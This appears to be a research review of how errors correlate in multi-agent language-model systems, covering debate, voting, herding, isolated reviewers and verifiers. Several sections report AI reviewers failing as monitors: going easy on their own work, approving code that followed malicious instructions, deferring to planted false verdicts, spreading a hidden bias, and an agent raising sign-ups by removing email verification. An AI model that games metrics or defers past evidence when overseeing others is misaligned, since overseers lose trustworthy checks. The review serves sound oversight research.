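A model's family is a less useful guide to shared errors when models from different developers fail together. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zinner and Rozza and colleagues also found that developer or lineage predicted shared failures poorly, so a designer should check how models' errors correlate before weighting votes by family.

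### Choosing members by joint failure

A designer with a set of past cases and correct answers can measure joint failure directly. By the accuracy limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the largest possible gain over the best member is:

best member's error rate − rate at which every member is wrong

On a competition maths benchmark, the best of 67 models was wrong on 16.4% of questions and all 67 were wrong on 5.2%, so no vote or selector could beat the best model by more than 11.2 points. If the possible gain is worth less than the cost of running the extra models, the designer can use the best model alone.

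Correlations between pairs of models are not enough for this calculation, as the two imaginary teams show. On the maths benchmark, a one-factor model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of questions, but they all failed on 5.2%. Measuring this rate directly requires many cases, however. The 5.2% comes from 17 questions out of 330, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

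The designer needs to know how often all members fail together when using a selector, and how often the wrong answer wins when using a vote. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) applies a similar idea to merging by choosing proposers that complement one another. In one setting, its most successful method reached 49.8% accuracy, compared with 38.0% when the best model wrote all the proposals and 44.1% for a standard mixture. In another, its most successful method reached 81.2%, compared with 78.6% for the best model's proposals and 75.7% for the standard mixture, while selecting proposers for diversity reached only 74.2%.

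### Tasks where a test can identify the right answer

If a test accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, adding even a weak model can't make a team less accurate, because the test rejects the model's wrong answers. The model helps whenever it alone is right. Such a test may exist for a program with a complete set of checks or a proof in a language that a computer can verify. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that the best of 18 models solved 82.5% of 63 hard programming problems, while 92.1% were solved by at least one model. With a perfect test, a team of all 18 could therefore have solved nearly 10 percentage points more of the problems than the best model did.

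The quality of the members matters again when the test is imperfect. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, 98.8% of its answers that pass the test are right. For a model that is right only 20% of the time, the figure is 83%. And if several models share a mistake that the test misses, as with the circle error in Ron and colleagues' programs, the test will accept it from all of them.

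## What happens to agents' judgements when they share a context?

Most of the agents compared so far answered separately. In working systems, agents often read the same instructions and documents, and many also read one another's answers. Shared input can make similar agents act alike even when they don't communicate, and reading one another's answers can make them converge further.

### Acting alike without communicating

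Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes copies of a model making the same choice when they had many options. In one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs had no obvious way to copy one another, so the model and the prompt probably explain the shared title.

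Agents that behave similarly can cause a failure even if none of them has a fact wrong. For example, frequent polling may work for one agent, but not when every agent does it. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents flooded it with programs that polled 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

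These are examples from Anthropic's own experiments, not estimates of how often such failures happen. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models.

Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, measured how a shared input affects joint failure. He gave eight model services tasks in arithmetic, constraints, information extraction and tool calls, each with a planted error. In one condition, all eight received the same version of the error. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. To succeed, a service had to flag the error, locate it, supply the correct replacement in a required format and give a final answer.

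The average failure rate barely changed, from 59.2% with separate draws to 59.9% with a shared error. But the number of tasks that all eight services failed rose from 77 to 117 out of 1,677 (4.6% to 7.0%).

Sharing an error can make agents more likely to fail together without changing their average failure rate. Suppose eight agents attempt a task with two equally likely errors, one that defeats an agent 40% of the time and one that defeats it 80% of the time. The average failure rate is 60% whether the error is drawn separately for each agent or once for all of them. With separate draws, all eight fail with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. With a single shared draw, they all fail with probability (0.4⁸ + 0.8⁸)/2, or 8.4%. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, because a shared input makes the task hard for every agent at once.

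Sharing the error was only one source of dependence in Zinner's experiment. Independent services with an average failure rate of 59.2% would all fail together on at most 1.5% of tasks. The services in the experiment did so about three times as often, even when their errors came from separate draws.

The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. Its main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the protocol. Zinner also skipped a required check before collecting data, and the study later failed that check. He compared the averages and the joint failures only after the planned analysis. The share of tasks on which at least half the services failed fell slightly, from 69.7% to 69.0%, so the increase in joint failures would matter most to a system that needs just one correct repair.

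Shared documents may also align agents' decisions. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varied the proportion of retrieved documents that trading agents had in common and linked this overlap to herding.

### Conformity, polarization and inertia

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when agents repeatedly score the same work and read the results of each round. They defined three measures:

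- Conformity occurs when the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization occurs when the average score moves closer to the nearest end of the scale.
- Inertia occurs when the average score changes less than it did between the previous two rounds.

The table shows all three in an imaginary panel of four reviewers who score a program from 1 to 5.

| Round | Scores | Variance | Distance of average from nearest end | Change in average |
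|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.19 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

None of the measures depends on whether the scores are right. If the programmer fixed real faults between rounds, the reviewers in the table had good reason to agree on a higher score. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also looked for harm in the outcomes of three tasks.

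| Task | Material | Scoring agents | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 280 prompts designed to induce security flaws | Reviewers of security, efficiency, correctness and readability | 1 to 5 |
| Hiring | 200 pairs of job descriptions and résumés, with 40 versions of each résumé | Evaluators of expertise, experience, impact and readiness | 1 to 5 |
| Peer review | 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference | A pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist | 1 to 10 |

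Ganesh and colleagues ran each system for five rounds and repeated every run ten times with different random seeds. They used nine models for code and seven for the other tasks. In most settings, the variance between agents fell by about half or more. The average score moved by as much as half a point towards one end of the scale, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first.

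In code generation, the review rounds reduced the overall rate of security vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But some kinds became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use (an average score of at least 3), including flaws that let an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another address or insert false entries in a program's logs. The generator kept introducing these flaws while the reviewers grew more confident in the code. Several models had the same blind spots, so an attacker who found one such flaw might be able to exploit it in many unrelated programs.

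The hiring experiment tested whether one biased agent could change the others. The 40 versions of each résumé differed only in details such as languages and hobbies, which hinted at the candidate's ethnicity and gender. For two rounds, one evaluator had hidden instructions to favour candidates according to stereotypes. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and remained so after Ganesh and colleagues removed the instructions. In a further test on one model, introducing the bias in an early round and leaving it in place for longer both strengthened the lasting effect. The bias probably persisted because every evaluator read each round's scores and explanations in the next round.

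In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas gained or lost with every model. Differences in paper quality could explain some of the gap, but not why it grew as the agents discussed the papers.

### Why resampling and mixed models did not help

Rerunning the system with a new random seed changed the scores and the wording of the code, but each run still converged in much the same way. The seed affected where the agents started but had little effect on how they responded to one another, so the same vulnerabilities grew and the same research areas declined across the ten runs.

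Mixing models also left all three harms in place. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that model families share. That explanation fits the code and peer review results, where different models had the same weaknesses even before anyone combined them. It fits the hiring result less well, because the bias there came from one evaluator's instructions. A simpler explanation for that result is that evaluators built on different models still read the biased evaluator's scores and reasons.

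Only the hiring experiment put different models on the same panel. In the code experiment, one model wrote the programs and another acted as all four reviewers. In the peer review experiment, the author, the reviewers and the agent that summarised the discussion ran on different models, but the three reviewers shared one. These tests show that a reviewing panel from another model family can miss the same flaws as before, but not whether a panel in which every member runs on a different model would catch more of them.

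### Does group size change the result?

*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) found that groups of five agents converged while groups of three did not. The agents ran on GPT-4o with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist, and assessed gender stereotypes in the workplace. Each agent assigned probabilities to five categories, including "neutral". From time to time, an agent received its own earlier answer, the average of the others' answers and an instruction about how much weight to give each.

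Liu measured how far each agent's answer moved from its previous one after blending in the others' views, then divided the average shift with communication by the average shift without it. A ratio below 1 counts as convergence.

| Text condition | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Five agents, with others' answers | 0.80 |
| Five agents, no messages | 0.98 |
| Five agents, irrelevant text in place of others' answers | 1.08 |
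| Three agents, with others' answers | 1.14 |

The first three rows suggest that the others' answers caused the convergence, since other text of the same length did not. However, the message included an instruction to give the others' average a weight of about 40%, so some of the convergence was compliance. The message also repeated the agent's own earlier answer, which could have made the agent more consistent without any influence from the group.

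The result for groups of three is weaker. Liu gives no confidence interval for it, and the ratio tracks each agent's own shifts, so a value above 1 doesn't show that the agents moved apart. In a version of the task with images, groups of three scored 1.06 compared with the text baseline but 0.83 compared with agents that saw images and did not communicate. The second comparison is more suitable, and it shows that those groups converged.

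The number of agents can still affect a group's judgement. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of different sizes built from the same model and doing the same task. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group involved in the work, changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse the group's choice. Designers therefore cannot assume that a test with three agents predicts what thirty will do.

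Liu also found that convergence depended on what was in the current prompt. Agents' shifts fell when the prompt included other agents' answers and rose again when it didn't. When the answers were included in every round, the average shift dropped from 0.438 to 0.001 in ten rounds. The bias in Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panels persisted after its source was gone, but the earlier discussion was probably still in the evaluators' contexts.

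### Herding on other agents' choices

Agents can influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a running count of earlier choices alone would influence agents. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

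For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents made these choices without any information about the others. Eight populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, and another eight also saw the songs ranked by that number. Every population started from zero, so any early lead came from the agents' own choices.

When agents could not see recommendation counts, randomly chosen halves of a population gave almost the same share of recommendations to each song. When they could see the counts, populations of the same model ended up with different favourites. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the isolated population did. This held for 12 models when agents saw only the counts and for all 13 when they also saw the ranking. A song with 300 recommendations may therefore owe many of them to the preferences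 of a few early agents.

More capable models herded less, though all the models herded to some degree. When agents saw the ranking, populations without step-by-step reasoning moved 3.2 times as far from the choices they made in isolation as populations with step-by-step reasoning. The correlation between this movement and a general index of capability was −0.85.

Hashemi and colleagues modelled their experiment on Music Lab, a study published in 2006 in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 groups with visible download counts, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal. The agents did not consistently correct in this way, and the average change was close to zero when the ranking was visible. The comparison with people is only approximate, because they listened to music and the agents read lyrics. Each population of agents also used a single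 model, so the results do not show how a mixed population would behave.

Following the majority can also lead a group to a position that its members would not choose alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated discussions of 100 pairs of opinions with nine models. Each agent tended to follow the majority and also had its own bias towards certain positions. Agents that were individually aligned with human values could settle into stable misaligned states as a group.

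### Debate and voting

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over one or more rounds. The system then usually takes a majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that debating agents answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 69.0% for a vote without debate. On grade-school maths, the figures were 85.0% and 81.0%. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group finished with the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not have achieved. But the agents tended to go along with one another.

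In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested several forms of debate among five copies of a model, using questions from seven benchmarks. They found that voting accounted for most of the gain attributed to debate.

| Model | Average single agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The largest reversal was in arithmetic, where five Qwen agents were right on 99% of problems when they voted immediately, but on only 76% after two rounds of all reading each other's answers. Debate did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks, including medical questions answered by agents with different personas (84.2% against 82.4%). With a larger Qwen model, voting matched or narrowly beat the best form of debate on both benchmarks tested. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*,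 report that on hard benchmarks, debate among copies of a model often did worse than one isolated model.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of belief. An agent holds a count for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to the count of every answer it reads. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of another agent that is also right 60% of the time. Its expected chance of being right in the next round is

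0.6 · (4/6) + 0.4 · (3/6) = 0.6

Debate changes an agent's belief but, on average, doesn't bring it closer to the truth. A process with this property is called a martingale. This result assumes that a wrong answer persuades an agent as easily as a right one. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

If debate leaves each agent as accurate as before but makes the agents agree more, they share more of their errors, and the final vote cancels out fewer of them. This could explain how debate can do worse than an immediate vote even though it gives the agents more information and uses more computation.

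### When does convergence correct errors?

Suppose three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and after a debate they all adopt whichever answer had a majority at the start.

| Agents that are right | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 78.4% |
| Two | 44.1% | 0% |
| One | 18.9% | 0% |
| None | 2.7% | 21.6% |

The majority is right 78.4% of the time both before and after the debate, so the debate has removed the dissenting votes without correcting any of the majority's errors. The odds that a unanimous answer is right were 12.7 to 1 before the debate, but are only 3.6 to 1 afterwards. Someone who sees only the final answers will trust the group too much, and won't see the split votes that could have flagged a doubtful case for a person to check.

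Real debates can come close to this. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate, and compared the results with "reflection", in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. This separates the effect of communication from the effect of thinking again. They did this for three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters.

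After three rounds, debate was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models. The gain for the third was 0.5 points and could have been due to chance. All three agents gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reflection. When agents initially split two to one and later became unanimous, they chose the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

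Longer debates removed almost all the remaining independence. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents initially disagreed, the answers of three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the error correlation was at least 0.9 for debate and at most about 0.4 for reflection.

To find out when agents changed their minds, Batra and colleagues also made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In cases where an agent changed its answer, this forced answer already matched its later one 49% to 65% of the time in debate, compared with 13% to 35% in reflection. The reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore often justify a decision the agent has already made, so it is poor evidence that the agent checked the argument independently.

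The reasoning in another agent's message influenced agents more than the bare answer did, accounting for 69% of the combined effect of the two in one model and 60% in another. Agents also gave more weight to a source with a good stated track record than to one with a prestigious title. These responses can correct errors if sound arguments persuade agents more than unsound ones and the stated track record is true.

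Choi and colleagues showed how much debate could improve if agents kept every correct answer they gave, a rule that required access to the answer key. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. Two other methods needed no answer key and steered agents towards the previous round's majority answer, which contains no information that a vote has not already used. Both beat ordinary debate, but their averages of about 76% were slightly below the 76.9% from an immediate vote.

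Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to give right answers an advantage in debate. They sampled more answers than they needed and started the debate with as many different ones as possible, so that the right answer was more likely to be among them. They also trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of other agents' confidence, rewarding high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. These methods outperformed ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks.

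If six of nine samples agree, their agreement is some evidence for that answer. Choosing a debate's starting answers for variety discards this evidence, so the agents must make up for the loss by recognising the best argument. Stated confidence can help only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones on the question at hand. Agents that have all learned the same falsehood may be equally confident in it, and telling each other so would make them harder to correct.

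## What should one agent be kept from seeing?

Hiding information from agents can stop errors from spreading between them, but it can't prevent mistakes that each would make alone. Designers hide several kinds of material, each to address a different source of dependence.

| Material hidden from an agent | Dependence this can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' answers, until it has committed to its own | Copying and conformity | Mistakes from a shared model, training data or evidence |
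| The author's conversation and reasoning | Accepting the author's argument, or going easy on the model's own work | Faults the reviewer can't recognise in any context |
| Earlier reviews | Deference to a previous verdict | Faults that both reviewers overlook |
| The original request | Checking only what the request mentions | Omissions that show up only against the request |
| Some of the evidence, so that agents read different documents | One misleading document fooling everyone | Documents that copy one another, and each model's own weaknesses |

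A system that uses agreement as evidence should save the agents' first answers and count those, because hiding agents' answers from each other keeps the answers independent only in the first round. In Zinner's tests, using different models separated errors more than giving agents different documents did, so different documents are no substitute for different models.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

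A coding agent can review a program in the same conversation where it wrote the program, or a system can send only the program to a new session of the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared these two setups on the same work. Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, from 0 to 10. The fix appeared either in the model's own turn or in a user message in a new conversation.

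When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix outranked a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated each fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions if the code appeared as its own earlier work.

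Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. The bias was much weaker when another model had written the work, so a developer who tests a reviewer only on code it didn't write will overestimate how well it reviews its own.

A fresh session may also help because it is shorter. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from nearly finished reasoning and had models continue it with different amounts of other text in the prompt. With more of this text, the models finished sooner and used fewer of the words that usually accompany self-checking.

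### Song's experiment

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence between an author and a reviewer. Context independence means the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. Temporal independence means it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier reviews. Structural independence means it isn't subordinate to the author, and model independence means it is a different model. All four describe how a review is arranged, so a review can have them all and still miss the same errors as another review.

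The experiment used 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song compared ten kinds of review, running each three times on every artifact, for 900 sessions.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports):

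2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a reviewer that reports ten problems, including three of the five planted errors, has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 40%. The table shows the average F1 for each kind of review.

| Reviewer | Without the original request | With the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
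| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, same session | – | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | – | 21.7% |

A fresh session without the request scored 28.6%, not significantly higher than the 27.1% for a review in the original session. This comparison removes both the request and the rest of the conversation. A fresh session with the request scored only 23.8%, so there is no sign that removing the conversation helped by itself. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, but its significance test used only the first of three runs. In the second run, the same-session review scored slightly higher. Song dropped the third same-session run from the new analysis because its records might not have been genuine model output.

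The only review that differed significantly from the fresh one was a second look in the same session, which was worse.

Khullar and colleagues found a much clearer benefit, possibly because their models were judging their own mistakes. In Song's experiment, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no argument for them. Rating a finished fix is also a different task from finding particular faults, and a fresh session might make a model less lenient without helping it find more faults.

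The overlap between reviews fits this explanation. When one Claude review was fresh and the other was not, both found 59.9% of the errors that at least one of them found. When both were fresh, the overlap was 52.2%, and for a fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review it was 46.1%. Changing the model seems to have affected which errors the reviewers found more than changing the context did, although overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

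### One reviewer from another model

In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The two models still missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

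The comparison can't show whether the mixed pair did better because its members were different or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. Replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review changes both. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. To separate the two explanations, several models of similar reviewing ability would each have to write artifacts and review their own and all the others' work.

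The method used to match findings to planted errors may also have favoured the mixed pair, because it relied partly on Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English. When Song reanalysed public data from another error-detection benchmark, mixing models raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 points, which was not a detectable difference.

On code, a fresh Claude review scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored at most 37.2%, but on tutorials, every review by another model beat every review by Claude. In 136 of their 1,995 false positives, reviewers from other companies appeared to reject a feature or tool as non-existent, perhaps because it was missing from their training data.

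Hiding the request raised the scores of both Gemini models and Claude, but not GPT-5.4's. These differences are weak evidence. Song did not test the Gemini differences for significance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as finding nothing. A reviewer without the request can't notice that the author left out something the user asked for, so this kind of review can supplement an ordinary one but not replace it.

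### Hiding earlier verdicts

A reviewer that reads an earlier verdict may adopt it even after finding evidence against it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models a record of an agent's work and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge decided three times whether the agent had completed the task, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict.

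After seeing the false verdict, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the false verdict.

The effect may be smaller between agents. In a related test, a statement attributed to an earlier AI judge influenced the reviewer less than one attributed to a human expert, though still substantially. Asking the reviewer to check for a fault had much less influence than asserting that the fault was there. A system could therefore pass on an earlier reviewer's concerns as questions.

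These tests measured harm when the earlier verdict was wrong, but in practice that verdict is often right. Simple measures against the bias reduced harmful changes but also lost helpful corrections. Hiding the earlier review until the second reviewer has committed to a verdict avoids some of this loss, because the system can still compare the two verdicts and investigate any disagreement.

### Three working designs

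Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, describe a system for calculations in theoretical physics that uses two verifiers with different views of the work:

1. A main agent records each assumption, derivation and computation in a shared ledger, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
2. When the main agent considers a step pivotal, it calls a step verifier. This verifier sees only that entry and the entries it depends on. It restates the claim, checks whether those entries support it and tries to derive the result another way with its own tools.
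3. If the verifier rejects the step, the main agent must correct it and redo any work that relied on it.
4. Before the system releases an answer, a second verifier reads the whole ledger, works backwards from the answer to the original problem and recalculates key quantities.

The step verifier never sees the rest of the argument, so the argument can't sway it. The second verifier can notice a missing step that the first couldn't see. But the main agent chooses which steps to check. The ledger also includes the step verifier's verdicts, so the second verifier may defer to them.

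*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses six roles to check whether an agent has completed a task. One role lists the requirements the finished work must meet. It sees the task and some basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's explanation, its answer or the files it produced. The agent therefore can't redefine success as "the provided tests pass". Other roles extract the agent's claims, look for gaps in the planned checks, choose a method for each check, run it and review the evidence. An ordinary program calculates the verdict from the results, so no model can approve the work by itself.

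Sun and colleagues used this system to choose among five attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it got credit for choosing a successful one on 30, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored written records of the attempts. The system's score may be inflated because a tie for first place counted as a success if any tied attempt was correct. The system also ran its own checks, which the scoring method did not, so the gain can't be attributed to isolation.

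In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes reusable instructions and scripts for a task without access to the official tests. A separate session of the same model writes substitute tests. It sees the task, the input files and the first agent's output, but not that agent's conversation, reasoning or code. It recalculates the expected values or takes them from reference facts that a separate web search collected. A program then runs the tests and returns any failures to the first agent, which can revise its work up to three times.

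The substitute tests agreed with the official ones on 60.7% of 84 tasks. Of the 58 tasks that passed the substitute tests, 33 (57%) also succeeded on the official ones, compared with 49% of all tasks, so a pass was only modest evidence of success. Some of the failures were near misses under a strict standard, but in eleven cases the output had the right form and was only partly correct. Isolation kept the test writer from copying the first agent's reasoning but could not supply knowledge the test writer lacked.

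None of the three projects compared its design with an otherwise identical one without isolation. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) removed an isolated validation stage from a research agent, and the agent's score on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, fell from 61.8% to 57.0%. But this change removed the validation as well as the isolation. A fairer test would keep the validator and let it read the agent's earlier reasoning.

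Reviewers still need the evidence itself. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), hiding 75% of the evidence in a record of an agent's actions caused more failures of judgement than hiding 25%, for both models and on both benchmarks.

### How isolation leaks

A new session isn't isolated if it can reach the old one's material by another route. Yan and colleagues' test writer worked in the same container (a closed-off computing environment) as the agent it was testing. Only its instructions and the separate session kept it from the agent's code. Song ran GPT-5.4 through a tool that could read files in its working directory, and has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files, but it may still have opened them.

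Showing a verifier the records of an agent's work can lead it to repeat the agent's mistakes. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier used the agent's recorded ranking as the reference and approved the answer. A stronger model in the verifying roles did not approve it, but both models accepted a recovered database after checking it against the agent's own repaired copy.

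Summaries, shared memory and search results can have the same effect. A coordinator's summary that begins "after the successful migration" gives the reviewer a verdict, and a note saved to shared memory can carry a verdict into a later session. If agents save reports to a searchable library, an isolated agent may retrieve another agent's conclusion and treat it as outside evidence. To keep answers out of search results, Yan and colleagues removed the benchmark's name from every query, but a filter like this can't exclude a page that gives the answer without naming the benchmark.

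Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes how to keep repeated attempts at a programming task separate. Each attempt gets a new conversation, a clean copy of the code and the same prompt, and the researcher deletes the later version history because it could contain the solution. The method is meant to detect solutions that a model memorised in training, on the assumption that the model will keep reproducing them in isolated sessions.

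An audit can start with a log of everything that entered each agent's context, but it should also test whether the barriers hold. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, put a secret string (a canary) on a server that their agent was not supposed to reach. Before each run, they confirmed that a trusted program could fetch the string and that the agent could not, even with the server's exact address. They also checked that the agent could not read the protected data through its own files. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output and files for the string and never found it.

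A canary detects copied text but not a paraphrased conclusion. To test for a paraphrased leak, an auditor could borrow Brown and colleagues' method and plant a false verdict in the material that should be hidden from the reviewer, then check whether the reviewer's decisions change.

Yan and colleagues audited program code, containers, logs and prompts, and disclosed one remaining channel. When the system asked for deeper tests, it used a single pass-or-fail result from the official tests. A test writer can infer from that result that its own tests were too easy.

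### Checks outside the models

Isolation changes what a reviewer reads, but the reviewer's verdict is still a model's judgement. An executed test or a measurement can add information that no agent had. Park and Choi compared these kinds of evidence by having an agent edit a website's sign-up pages. A simulator counted sign-ups based on features such as page size and the number of steps. After each edit, one of three methods determined whether the edit was kept. The table shows averages over three runs of six edits each, starting from 33.3 sign-ups.

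| Basis for keeping an edit | Kept edits that reduced sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 113.0 |

The stronger model also rejected 38% of the edits that would have increased sign-ups. It was a separate judge with a critical prompt, but nothing it could read showed how the simulated visitors would respond. On a second task, requirements such as an email field and exactly three steps were visible in the files, and the same judge accepted no unproductive edits. An external check is therefore most valuable when the evidence of success is not in the text. The pilot was small, and the simulator's score was perfect by definition, because the same count decided which edits to keep and measured the result.

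A measurement can also track the wrong thing. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator recorded more sign-ups, but the judge objected that the new accounts would be unverified.

Running tests can also miss errors. Sun and colleagues describe a program for calculating eigenvectors (directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks) that passed its benchmark's official tests, which checked correctness on just one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the program failed. When several agents rely on the same incomplete test, it is a shared cause of failure.

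## Do separate roles make agents fail differently?

Designers often give agents roles just by changing their instructions, for example by telling one to act as a sceptic and another as an advocate. Such a persona changes an agent's tone and priorities but leaves it with the same model, documents and question. A functional role changes the agent's task, evidence, tools or authority. Examples include a test writer that never sees the code and a reviewer that can reject a program but not edit it.

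A persona can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, but it can change how readily the model accepts a claim. Suppose a sceptic and an advocate run on the same model, and we score how convincing the model finds each claim from 0 to 100. The sceptic accepts claims above 70 and the advocate accepts claims above 40, so they disagree about claims that score in between. But both accept a false claim that scores 90 and reject a true claim that scores 20.

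A functional role can expose errors like these because it gives the agent different evidence or a different problem to solve. For example, an agent that runs a program on a new input may notice a wrong output even if it would have written the same bug itself.

### Different personas

According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), most debate systems run every agent on the same base model, and designers usually assign personas by hand without testing their effect separately. Yang and colleagues tested that effect by comparing agents given different expert personas, such as a mathematician and a careful logician, with agents given only a default prompt. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for teams that mixed three small models.

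| Agents | Vote, no personas | Vote, personas | Debate, no personas | Debate, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 87.3% | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 93.7% | 75.4% | 85.7% |

Judging by the percentages, the test had 126 problems, so with eight agents, personas helped the vote solve four more problems and the debate thirteen more. The two-agent debate solved one fewer with personas. Even with personas, the eight-agent debate was less accurate than a vote without them. Personas may have helped the debate mainly by making agents less willing to adopt one another's answers, which they can't do in a vote.

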